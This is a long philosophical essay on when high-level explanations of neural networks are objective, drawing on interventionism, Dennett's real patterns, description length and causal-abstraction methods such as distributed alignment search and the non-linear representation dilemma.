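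Woodward's original rule required the values of the cause to match the values of the effect one to one. This gives no reason to prefer the more general explanation, that the pigeon pecks because the target is red, over the explanation that it pecks because the target is scarlet. "Red or not red" matches "peck or no peck", but so does "scarlet or cyan", because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan.

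The natural repair is to require that the cause variable be exhaustive, covering all the circumstances in which the effect would or wouldn't occur, but this favors explanations that list many alternative causes. "Scarlet or cyan" isn't exhaustive because it leaves out green, purple and crimson, but "red or not red" also falls short if the pigeon would peck when someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with an electric current. The most exhaustive cause would then be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or stimulation". Similarly, the best explanation of the shortage of rabbits would be that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that buried the warrens. Franklin-Hall says that explanations at this level of abstraction suffer from "explanatory hypoxia".

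A third requirement, stability, counts against the long disjunction. A causal relation is more stable if it depends on fewer background conditions. A red target causes pecking only if there is light and a working path from the eye to the brain. The long disjunction depends on those conditions and on separate ones for food, tickling and stimulation, so it is less stable. A balance between exhaustivity and stability might therefore favor "red". But Franklin-Hall can build the background conditions into the variable. Its first value covers every complete set of circumstances in which the pigeon would peck, and its second value covers all the others. This relation depends on no further conditions, so it is maximally stable.

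| Cause of the pecking (and the alternative) | What favours it | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| A scarlet target (a cyan one) | Its values match the outcomes one to one | It leaves out all other colours |
| A red target (one of another colour) | It also covers every colour | It leaves out food, tickling and stimulation |
| A red target, food, tickling or stimulation (none of these) | It also covers every kind of trigger | It leaves open which trigger was present |
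| Any complete circumstances in which the pigeon would peck (any others) | It also needs no background conditions | It is nearly empty |

So without limits on admissible variables, interventionism either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations or favors ones with almost no content. The limits could come from metaphysics, such as Lewis's natural properties, or from human practice. Franklin-Hall objects to John Campbell's proposal that good explanations use variables we can currently manipulate, because the right level of explanation would then change with our technology. If only a practical limit of this kind worked, that would support observer-relativity, since the privileged features of a network would be those that people happened to have the tools to adjust.

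Franklin-Hall also sets aside a comparison that is at least as important for circuits. When a driver presses the accelerator and the car speeds up, we can explain this with a single relation between pedal and speed, or by describing how the car's parts connect. She says the second explanation always answers more questions, because it also covers what would happen if the relation between pedal and speed broke down. A full account of a network's weights has the same advantage over a circuit diagram.

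### Why red is better than scarlet

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, accepts that "red" should count as a better explanation than "scarlet or cyan" but denies that the long disjunction should then count as better than "red". An intervention that turns the target cyan also turns it from red to non-red. The red explanation therefore contains everything we learn from the scarlet-or-cyan one and also covers all the other colours.

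The disjunctive explanation, that the pigeon pecked because of a red target, food or tickling, lacks some of the information in the red explanation. If we know only the disjunction, we can't tell whether a change of colour alone would have prevented the pecking, since someone might have been tickling the pigeon at the time. If we know that the cause was the red target, we can tell. Each explanation has information that the other lacks, so an interventionist can stop at "red". The cases differ because one target can't be both scarlet and cyan, while tickling can occur with any colour.

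Woodward treats the colour of the target and the tickling as separate variables because an experimenter can change either one without the other. A blindfold would break the connection between colour and pecking but not the one between tickling and pecking, and merging the two variables would discard that fact. He replaces the one-to-one rule with a comparative one, on which an explanation is preferable, other things being equal, if it more fully shows what the effect depends on.

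This answers much of the variables problem without appealing to human tastes, but Woodward's new rule only permits the coarser variable and doesn't require it. If a reasoner had a complete list of shades and knew which of them make the pigeon peck, the list would do exactly as well as "red" under the rule. Woodward doesn't claim that a high-level explanation would beat a low-level one if we could produce both.

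That also counts against the view that omitting detail is a virtue in itself. "Red" is a better explanation than "scarlet or cyan" because it gives more information about what the pecking depends on. But it gives the same information as the complete list, in fewer words. For a reasoner who already has the list, "red" only saves effort, as the third premise implies.

But the list itself shows that the difference between scarlet and crimson doesn't affect the pigeon's pecking. This is a fact about the pigeon that unlimited memory wouldn't make false, and a reasoner who wanted to know what the pecking depends on would have to take it into account.

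### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward calls this kind of fact conditional irrelevance. Let E be the explanandum, Y the low-level variables and X one or more high-level variables whose values Y determines. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X if three things are true:

- Some intervention on X changes E.
- Some intervention on Y changes E.
- Once X has a given value, no intervention on Y that leaves X at that value changes E.

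In a deterministic system we can write E = F(Y) and X = g(Y). The third condition then says that F(y) = F(y′) whenever g(y) = g(y′). This is the same as saying that there is a function f with

F(y) = f(g(y))

so that X alone is enough to calculate E. In that case X screens off Y from E.

Take a unit in a network that receives two activations, h₁ and h₂, and outputs

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 3)

The output is ReLU(s − 3), where s = h₁ + h₂. Each activation matters by itself. For example, raising h₁ from 1 to 2 while h₂ stays at 4 raises the output from 2 to 3. But the sum screens off the individual activations, because once we know s, it makes no difference how they divide it between them. If s is 5, the output is 2 whether h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 4 or 2 and 3.

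If we add a second unit that takes only h₁ as input and outputs ReLU(h₁), its output is 1 for the pair (1, 4) and 2 for (2, 3), although the sum is 5 both times. The sum still screens off the parts from the first output, but not from the second or from the two outputs together. The first unit is the same as before, but we now have a second output to explain.

The result also depends on which interventions are allowed. Suppose we can cut the connection from h₂ to the first unit. The pairs (1, 4) and (4, 1) have the same sum, so they give the same output when both connections are in place. With the connection cut, the unit computes ReLU(h₁ − 3), which is 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second. An explanation that covers this kind of damage must therefore mention h₁ and h₂ individually, not just their sum.

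Conditional irrelevance alone doesn't select one level of detail. The pair (h₁, h₂) is trivially enough to calculate the output. A variable coarser than the sum is also enough, because all sums up to 3 give an output of 0 and can be grouped together. This is a small version of Franklin-Hall's problem. The coarser variable is no longer enough if we also want to cover changes to the constant in the formula. If the constant goes from −3 to −1, a sum of 1 still gives 0, but a sum of 2 now gives 1. We can still calculate the output from the sum if we track the constant separately.

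So the sum has an advantage over coarser variables for one explanandum and one range of interventions, but not for others. This doesn't depend on who is asking. A person, a Martian and an unlimited reasoner would get the same answer about the first unit under the same interventions. But in a model with billions of weights, only the unlimited reasoner could do just as well in practice by tracking every activation.

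When researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model began to talk about the bridge. This result bears on the first condition. To test the third, researchers would hold the feature's strength fixed, vary the rest of the layer's activity and check whether the model's tendency to mention the bridge stayed the same. If it changed a great deal, the feature would be one cause among several, and an explanation that cited it alone would omit other important causes.

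### What human limits can and can't explain

The fourth premise, that economy matters only to limited minds, may well be true. A reasoner who could do any calculation instantly would have little use for a shorter one. But human limits explain only why people look for high-level variables, not why they find ones that work.

Robertson argues that if biologists ignored quantum mechanics only because the equations are too hard for them, it would be a stroke of luck that biology succeeds so well without it. She concludes that the autonomy of the higher-level sciences isn't a product of our perspective or our cognitive limits. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff describe a world in which large-scale behaviour is extremely sensitive to small-scale detail, so an engineer would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer. In that world, we would have the same cognitive limits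 but no high-level explanations to use instead.

A researcher who hopes for a simple account of a network could be in that position. A few variables may not screen off the billions of others, however much anyone needs them to.

Robertson defines autonomy with probabilities, which lets her include cases where the screening is imperfect. Let B be the fact that the water in a kettle has reached 100°C, b the exact motion of its molecules, and A the fact that the water boils. The motion is relevant by itself, because

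P(A | b) > P(A)

Given the temperature, though, it makes little or no further difference:

P(A | B and b) ≈ P(A | B)

Autonomy in this sense is partial, and Robertson thinks much of the dispute comes from assuming it must be either complete or an illusion. One of her examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid at a quarter of the maximum speed. Anyone who knows where a glider is now can usually predict where it will be later without looking at the rest of the grid. But the prediction fails if a piece of debris drifts into the glider's path and destroys it, and foreseeing that requires knowing the detailed state of the grid.

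We can sometimes make the screening exact by stating the background conditions, such as "as long as nothing hits the glider". Even then, autonomy belongs to particular facts, not to a whole science. Evolutionary biology can explain without quantum mechanics why European robins migrate, but according to Robertson, explaining how they navigate requires it. Similarly, a circuit in a model might explain which token the model predicts but not how confident it is in the prediction.

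How accurate an approximation needs to be depends on its purpose, but the size of its error is the same for everyone. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, contrast steering a model with guaranteeing its safety. Similarly, Newtonian mechanics is accurate enough for predicting the path of a football but not for satellite navigation.

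## Compression as a test of whether a pattern is real

High-level descriptions usually get something wrong. The predicted path of a glider in the Game of Life is sometimes wrong because the glider hits debris, and a circuit fails to account for some of a model's answers. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offers a way to decide when a description with errors is still about something real, using belief as its subject. People predict one another's behaviour very well by attributing beliefs and desires, yet neuroscientists may never find a brain structure that matches a particular belief. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the way that a pattern in noisy data is real, whereas philosophers generally assumed that beliefs must either exist as viruses do or be fictions. He explains his view with six pictures made of dots.

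### Six frames of dots

Each picture, or frame, has ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row to make five black bars. Dennett calls this pattern "bar code". The program also changed some dots at random. People can still see the bars in most of the frames, but the sixth has so much noise that nothing remains of them.

Dennett asks how many bits it would take to send an exact copy of a frame. The obvious method is a bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and takes 900 bits for any frame. If the frame has bars, the sender can use fewer bits by stating the rule and then the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if there is a description of the data more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

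A pattern can therefore be real without anyone noticing it. If we split the 900 bits into groups of four and write each group as a single character, people can no longer see the bars, although the data are the same. Creatures with other senses might see patterns that people miss.

How much a sender saves depends on the noise and on the code for the errors. Suppose each dot has a probability p of having the wrong colour. The best possible code for the errors needs, on average,

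900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A simpler code lists the position of each error, at log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits, per error.

| Dots with the wrong colour | Errors under the ideal code | Errors listed by position |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (9 dots) | 73 bits | 88 bits |
| 10% (90 dots) | 422 bits | 883 bits |
| 25% (225 dots) | 730 bits | 2,208 bits |
| 50% (450 dots) | 900 bits | 4,416 bits |

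The rule for the bars also takes some bits to state. At 10 per cent noise, there is a saving only if the rule takes fewer than 478 bits with the ideal code, or fewer than 17 with the list of positions. The list wastes bits by specifying an order for the errors, which the receiver doesn't need to know.

Two of Dennett's frames have 25 per cent noise, so listing the exceptions to the bar pattern by position would take more than twice as many bits as the bit map. The bars still count as a real pattern for Dennett, because he requires only that some description shorter than the bit map exists.

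### What the Martians miss

Dennett had answered an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick ten years earlier, in *True Believers* (1981). The objection involves Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict the closing figures on Wall Street days ahead by following subatomic particles, so they don't need to think of anyone as having beliefs. Perhaps, then, people are believers only from the point of view of observers with human limitations.

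Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials. But he could have moved them in countless other ways, or someone else could have placed the order, and the market would have behaved the same way. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed a real pattern. The finger movements are conditionally irrelevant, because once we know the order, they make no further difference to the market.

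In a second example, a Martian and an Earthling hear Mrs Gardner on the phone, asking someone to bring wine when he comes home with his boss. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating details such as how the car will brake at a junction five miles away. If the Martian had no concept of belief, the Earthling's success would look like magic to him.

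However, the Martians, like any reasoner without limits, could work out that other finger movements would have made no difference. The example supports the claim that the pattern is there for any observer to find, but it doesn't show that the Martians need it. Dennett says that we are free to choose whether to predict people's behaviour from their beliefs, but that how well this works is an objective matter.

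Recognising a pattern can vastly reduce the calculation needed to make a prediction, as Dennett shows with the Game of Life. The game has one rule: at each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and any other cell is off. Yet a configuration of about 10¹³ cells could work as a general-purpose computer, and so could play chess. Someone who knew how to read the configuration could predict its next move by thinking about chess, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction would fail if the chess program played badly or debris damaged the machine.

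### Two patterns in the same data

Dennett won't say whether his view is a kind of realism or a kind of instrumentalism, which treats theories only as tools for prediction. He is less of a realist than Jerry Fodor, who thinks beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them. He is more of a realist than Richard Rorty, who in Dennett's account thinks the pattern of belief exists only for the observer. Dennett replies that people can bet successfully on the patterns of everyday psychology, unlike those of astrology.

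To explain this middle position, Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts frequent errors. Brown finds some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to calculate more. Both make money, and Dennett concludes that both patterns are real.

Description length can sometimes rank the two descriptions. Suppose Jones is wrong about 10 per cent of the dots and Brown about 5 per cent. Under the ideal code, Jones's errors take 422 bits per frame and Brown's take 258. For one frame, Brown's description is shorter overall if his extra rule needs fewer than 164 bits. Even if the rule is longer, he has to state it only once, so with enough frames his total description will be shorter than Jones's. This result doesn't depend on who compares them. Jones can still say that his bets are easier to work out, because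 description length doesn't count the calculation needed.

In Dennett's harder case, Jones and Brown interpret the beliefs of a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she will do but disagree about some important things. Sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, and nothing in their records helps either of them improve. Dennett says there may then be two conflicting patterns that are equally real, and that observers must choose between them on "idiosyncratic pragmatic grounds". In such a tie, only the choice between the patterns is observer-relative.

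### Does the shortest description depend on the language?

A sender might try to cheat by calling one frame "F" and transmitting only that letter. Dennett answers that a general system needs a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, so the names would be as long as the bit maps. But someone could design a language with a very short name for one favourite frame and slightly longer names for all the others.

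Mathematicians study this problem using Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of some data x in a programming language L, written K_L(x), is the length of the shortest program in L that prints x. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose languages L and M, there is a constant c such that, for all data x,

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c

This is because putting an interpreter for M, written in L, in front of the shortest M program for x gives an L program that prints x. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on x. The same argument works with L and M swapped, so c need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter.

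For a single frame, the constant can decide the result. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, that is far more than the 478 bits the bars save at 10 per cent noise. Over a thousand such frames, the bars save 478,000 bits, and the interpreter is only about 2 per cent of that. Two observers who start with different languages will therefore agree about the bars once they have enough data.

The theorem is less helpful when two descriptions differ by only a few bits. The label "the Golden Gate Bridge" is a little shorter than its grue-like rival, which mentions texts written before 2030, but the rival could be shorter in another language. No program can find the shortest description in every case, so researchers compare only the descriptions they have thought of.

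A sender can also gain only so much by choosing a convenient language. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, but fewer than 2⁸⁹⁰ strings of bits are more than ten bits shorter than the bit map, so in any one language fewer than one frame in a thousand can have a description that short. If the sender fixes the language before seeing the frame, a saving of hundreds of bits is almost certainly not luck, but if she designs the language afterwards, the saving is no evidence of a pattern.

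In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter version that doesn't refer to actual observers. They require a real pattern to be projectible, meaning that a physically possible computer could use it to work out something beyond the data it was given. A private name for one frame fails this condition. They also require that no other real pattern gives the same information with less computation, which they measure by logical depth, roughly the time a nearly shortest program takes to produce the data. Their test therefore counts the computation that Jones wanted to avoid, regardless of his preferences.

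### Grammar as a real pattern in language models

*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) treats grammatical notions such as "subject" as real patterns. For example, a model that has learned how English verbs agree with their subjects should give "are" a higher probability than "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The older model GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability in nearly all such comparisons. A single rule about subjects is far shorter than a list of which verb the model rates as more probable in every sentence, or a record of its activations.

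Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman, in a reply to Futrell and Mahowald, ask whether these patterns are in the sentences or in the system that produces them. They also object that the comparison with the Game of Life seems backwards. In the game, complicated objects arise from simple rules, whereas tidy grammar is supposed to arise from a messy network.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer that beliefs are a better comparison. People believe that the moon isn't made of cheese without ever having thought about it, so there may be nothing in their heads that consistently corresponds to this belief. Attributing the belief to them still helps predict what they will do. In the same way, grammar could be real even if no circuit in a brain or a network matches it.

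Dennett's second set of frames shows how this can happen. He scattered black dots around five centres, thinning them out gradually towards the edges. He then placed small windows at random, each containing three dots, and gave all three the colour of the majority. After many repetitions, bars with fairly sharp edges appeared, although the program contained no rule about ten black dots and ten white ones. "Bar code" describes the result well but reveals little about how it was produced. Similarly, a short description of a model's answers may reveal little about its circuits.

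The philosopher Raphaël Millière, who also replied to Futrell and Mahowald, thinks the idea of a real pattern is too broad, since many stable statistical regularities would qualify, while theories of grammar are usually theories about algorithms. He recommends interchange interventions, such as swapping the internal state that seems to record whether the subject is singular or plural, to see whether the verb changes as the algorithm predicts. Algorithms that pass many such tests would form a special class of real patterns. Futrell and Mahowald like the method but expect less clear-cut answers, partly because a very flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

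*Really Real Patterns* (2022) suggests guarding against this by asking how short a program could translate the physical system into the pattern. The length matters because we can turn any random frame of dots into perfect bars by changing the colour of the right dots, usually about 450. But the program has to contain the list of dots to change, which takes about 900 bits even under the ideal code, so the bars come from the program, not the frame.

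Compression also can't show which of several real patterns a network uses. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, apply Dennett's test to a network's input images. They trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer metastases in lymph-node tissue, using slides from one Dutch hospital. On new slides from that hospital, it scored a metastatic patch of tissue higher than a healthy one about 98 per cent of the time. On slides from another hospital, which prepared and stained them differently, the figure was 94 per cent. They conclude that the network had learned some regularities due to the disease and others due to the first hospital's procedures. Both kinds can make the images compressible, so both count as real patterns under Dennett's test.

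### Are simpler explanations more likely to be true?

We can score an SAE by description length too. To send one activation vector, we say which dictionary entries are active, how strongly, and what error remains. Suppose 300 entries are active, roughly the upper limit of the average that Templeton and colleagues reported. Saying which 300 they are takes about 3,900 bits with a dictionary of 1 million entries, and about 5,500 bits with one of 34 million. The larger dictionary gives a shorter description only if it saves more than this difference elsewhere, through smaller errors or fewer active entries. The penalty used in training depends on how active the entries are, but not on how many the dictionary contains.

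This score depends on how exact a copy we want. The SAEs in that study left up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained, and whether to encode that remainder too depends on what the copy is for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a broader framework for judging explanations of networks. They were responding to cases such as one in which two research teams gave incompatible but seemingly valid explanations of the same model. Their framework uses "explanatory virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These include accuracy (how probable the explanation makes the observed data), fruitfulness (how probable it makes data that wasn't available when it was devised), unification of separate observations, appeal to general laws, and simplicity, which they find current methods often neglect.

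There are at least three ways to measure an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities it mentions, the number of bits it takes to state given what we already know, and its Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, counting entities treats a very complicated entity and a very simple one as equal.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine simplicity with accuracy in a virtue they take from the physicist David Deutsch, that of being hard to vary. For an explanation E with complexity k(E), they define

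hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase this quantity. With base-2 logarithms, hv(E) is minus the total length of a description like Dennett's, with k(E) bits for the rule and −log₂ P(data | E) bits for the errors. Suppose we take the bar code with 10 per cent noise and add the patch "but dot 57 is black", where the rule makes it white. The patch raises the probability of that dot's actual colour from 0.1 to 1, which shortens the description of the errors by 3.3 bits, but naming the dot takes 9.8 bits. The patch makes the explanation worse, which is why adding exceptions one at a time is usually a bad way to fix a theory.

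One reason to treat simplicity as evidence of truth is that there are few short descriptions. If a short rule, in a language fixed beforehand, fits a lot of data, it is unlikely to fit by chance, so we have reason to expect the pattern to continue. But the same is true of complicated rules if they come from a short list written before anyone saw the data. The argument therefore doesn't favour the simpler of two rules that were both on the list and fit equally well, as "green" and "grue" do.

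We need some reason to expect a system to be simple in the relevant sense before we treat the simpler rule as more likely to be true. A neural network's training might provide that reason. Futrell and Mahowald describe large networks as having soft constraints that make them learn some solutions more readily than others. If researchers knew these constraints, they could measure simplicity in a language that gives the shortest descriptions to the solutions the networks learn most readily. A short description in that language would be evidence about the network regardless of who was observing it, though it might not match what people find simple. Without some such link to training, preferring the shorter of two equally accurate explanations is only a matter of convenience.

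## When a network counts as implementing an algorithm

An algorithm can describe a network's answers briefly and accurately without describing how the network arrives at them. Saying that the network implements the algorithm also means that the algorithm's intermediate steps correspond to states inside the network. Interchange interventions can test this, as in the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers.

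A correspondence between a system's states and an algorithm's steps is easy to find if people can freely choose which states go with which steps. Philosophers noticed this decades ago while debating whether rocks and walls implement programs. If researchers have the same freedom with neural networks, then a network implements whatever algorithm they read into it, and the algorithm is observer-relative.

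### Rocks and walls

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock sits on the ground for four seconds. The rock's exact physical state keeps changing and never repeats, because its molecules move and its surroundings affect it. We can therefore label all its states during the first and third seconds "A" and the others "B". Under this mapping the rock went through A, B, A, B, and other mappings would give any other four-step sequence.

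In 1992 Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him. He thought that some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so by the usual definition the wall is running WordStar. He used this to argue that computation is always observer-relative.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did, but an automaton's rules also determine what it would have done from other starting states. Because a clever mapping can sometimes cover those cases too, Chalmers added a second requirement. He replaced the automaton's single state with a list of components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the object, and those parts must affect one another as the rules specify. A wall is extremely unlikely to have parts that meet this requirement for WordStar.

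Researchers can apply Chalmers's conditions directly to a neural network because they can change any part of it and run it again. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the conditions an exact mathematical form.

### Matching interventions

Their starting point is a causal model, which consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from other variables. Their main example comes from a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs, perhaps two shapes and two faces, and must say whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Humans and chimpanzees can learn to do this, but pigeons haven't succeeded. One algorithm for the task has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

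B₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if A₃ = A₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first pair differs and the second pair matches, so B₁ is 0, B₂ is 1 and C is 0, meaning "different". An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant. If we hold B₁ at 1 on the same input, C becomes 1, meaning "same".

Now let L be a detailed model, such as a network, and H a simpler one, such as this algorithm. We need a function τ that translates states of L into states of H, and a function ω that does the same for interventions. Both must reach everything in H, so that no state or intervention of the algorithm is left without a counterpart. The pair (τ, ω) is an exact transformation if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

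τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Run(Lᵢ) stands for the values of all of L's variables after the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm under it.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this doesn't specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. For that we need a constructive abstraction, which requires separate parts, as Chalmers's account does. We divide the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, possibly with some variables left over. For each variable X of the algorithm, a function π_X must compute the value of X from its group alone. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if the functions τ and ω that result from this division form an exact transformation.

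### An equality network built by hand

Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that meets this definition. It takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, and its first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If the first two inputs are equal, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is positive. Their sum, p = h₁ + h₂, is the size of the difference within the first pair, and q = h₃ + h₄ is the size of the difference within the second. The next layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output gives these the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which makes it

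y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of 0 means "same" and a positive output means "different". With binary inputs there are four cases.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same |
| Unequal | Equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Different |
| Equal | Unequal | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | Different |
| Unequal | Unequal | 1 | 1 | 0 | Same |

Many other networks would give the same right answers, so to show that this one implements the algorithm, we match B₁ with the pair h₁ and h₂, and give B₁ the value 1 when the two units have equal values. We match B₂ with h₃ and h₄ in the same way, match C with y, and leave the second layer out of the mapping.

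On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the first layer's values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the output is 0.01, or "different". On (0, 0, 0, 0), h₁ and h₂ are both 0. Copying these two values into the first run lowers the output to 0, or "same". The algorithm gives the same result, because the copying changes B₁ from 0 to 1 and B₂ is already 1. With binary inputs, each pair of units can take only three combinations of values, so there are nine cases, and the network's output matches the algorithm's in all of them.

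The agreement depends on the range of inputs. Suppose the inputs could be any real numbers, and the first pair differed by 1 and the second by 0.001. The output would be about 0.008, which means "different", although both pairs are mismatched.

### Redrawing the parts

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When researchers trained networks on a version of the same task, they couldn't find groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but they found a match after rotating the activation space so that the variables lined up with new axes instead of with neurons. We should expect this if networks spread features over many neurons, as the superposition hypothesis holds.

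Geiger and colleagues call such a redescription a translation. It maps the old variables one-to-one to new ones, so it loses no information. They define a network L as implementing an algorithm H if H is an abstraction-under-translation of L, relative to a class of permitted translations. This means that some translation in the class turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. The definition doesn't specify which translations to permit.

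Another of their examples, a second circuit for the same task, shows how much a translation can do. One part, D₁, records whether A₁ = A₂. Another part, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies D₂. Nothing uses D₁, and no single part records whether A₃ = A₄. But if we define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ = D₂, the second circuit turns into the first.

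On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), D₁ and D₂ are both 1, so B₁ and B₂ are too. To set B₁ to 0 and leave B₂ alone, we have to change D₁ to 0 and then change D₂ to 0 as well, so that the two stay equal. The output changes to "different", as it would in the original algorithm, but only because we have overwritten the final answer. Many people will feel that the second circuit doesn't really carry out the first one's steps. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this intuition but keep their definition, for reasons given below.

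### Distributed alignment search

Researchers look for translations in trained networks with a method called distributed alignment search. They choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates should stand for each of the algorithm's variables. The alignment map φ turns the layer's activations into these new coordinates. To test a variable, they run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and copy the variable's coordinates from one to the other:

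h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with the variable's coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

The network then continues its base run from h′. If the map is right, the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the corresponding intervention. Training adjusts φ to make the outputs agree as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay the same. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of new test cases in which the outputs agree.

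In the original version, φ had to be a rotation or something equivalent, but the definition of implementation doesn't require this. Some networks may also store information in ways that no rotation can separate.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the definition becomes nearly empty if φ can be any one-to-one function. Every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

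- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the network give it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

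These conditions are fairly mild. The researchers proved that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but this seems rare in practice.

A simplified case shows how the proof works. Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the algorithm has one intermediate variable. We number the inputs and let φ map the activations for input 3 to (3, 3), those for input 7 to (7, 7), and so on. The first coordinate now identifies the input, so it can stand for any variable. If we copy it from input 7 into a run on input 3, we get (7, 3). No ordinary input produces this pair, so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. We work out what the algorithm would answer on input 3 with the variable's value from input 7, and send (7, 3) to activations that make the network give that answer. We won't run out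 of suitable activations, because tiny changes to them don't change the answer, which leaves infinitely many for each answer.

The network contributes little here beyond keeping the inputs distinct and being able to produce each answer. The algorithm's response to every intervention comes from a table we wrote into φ. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The result resembles Putnam's argument about the rock, except that the mapping now covers interventions and assigns the algorithm's variables to separate parts, as Chalmers wanted.

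A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so the researchers also tried to train some. They began with a small three-layer network for the equality task. Linear maps matched the two-comparison algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps, built from neural networks that can run backwards, scored almost perfectly at every layer, so the linear results alone don't establish that the comparisons are stored early on. The most complex maps scored over 80 per cent even on a network with random weights.

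All the maps scored only about 50 per cent on one algorithm, which copies the first input to an intermediate variable and does everything else in one step. The researchers suspect that their maps were too small, since the network seems to keep the necessary information. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived they are, but Sutter and colleagues had this difficulty with only one of the three algorithms they tried on this task.

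The second experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. At every model size, non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with models with random weights, even though those models couldn't do the task.

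The theorem assumes a network that gives correct answers, so it doesn't cover these models. This makes the result more troubling for the method, because models without the relevant skill still got a perfect score, and the skill must have come from the map.

Training reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout, even before training began. One- and two-layer maps became perfect only as training went on. A linear map's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

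Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss algorithms that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, the test rules out almost nothing. Sutter's team knows of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in a map for a better score.

### Would linear maps be enough?

The simplest solution is to permit only linear maps. This would exclude the table in the proof, and it fits the evidence that networks store many concepts as directions. The way later layers use activations may also give a reason for the restriction.

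But some networks store information non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols can encode each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size, so that two occurrences of the same symbol lie along one line. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. This gives the linear rule some support but doesn't show that no such variables exist.

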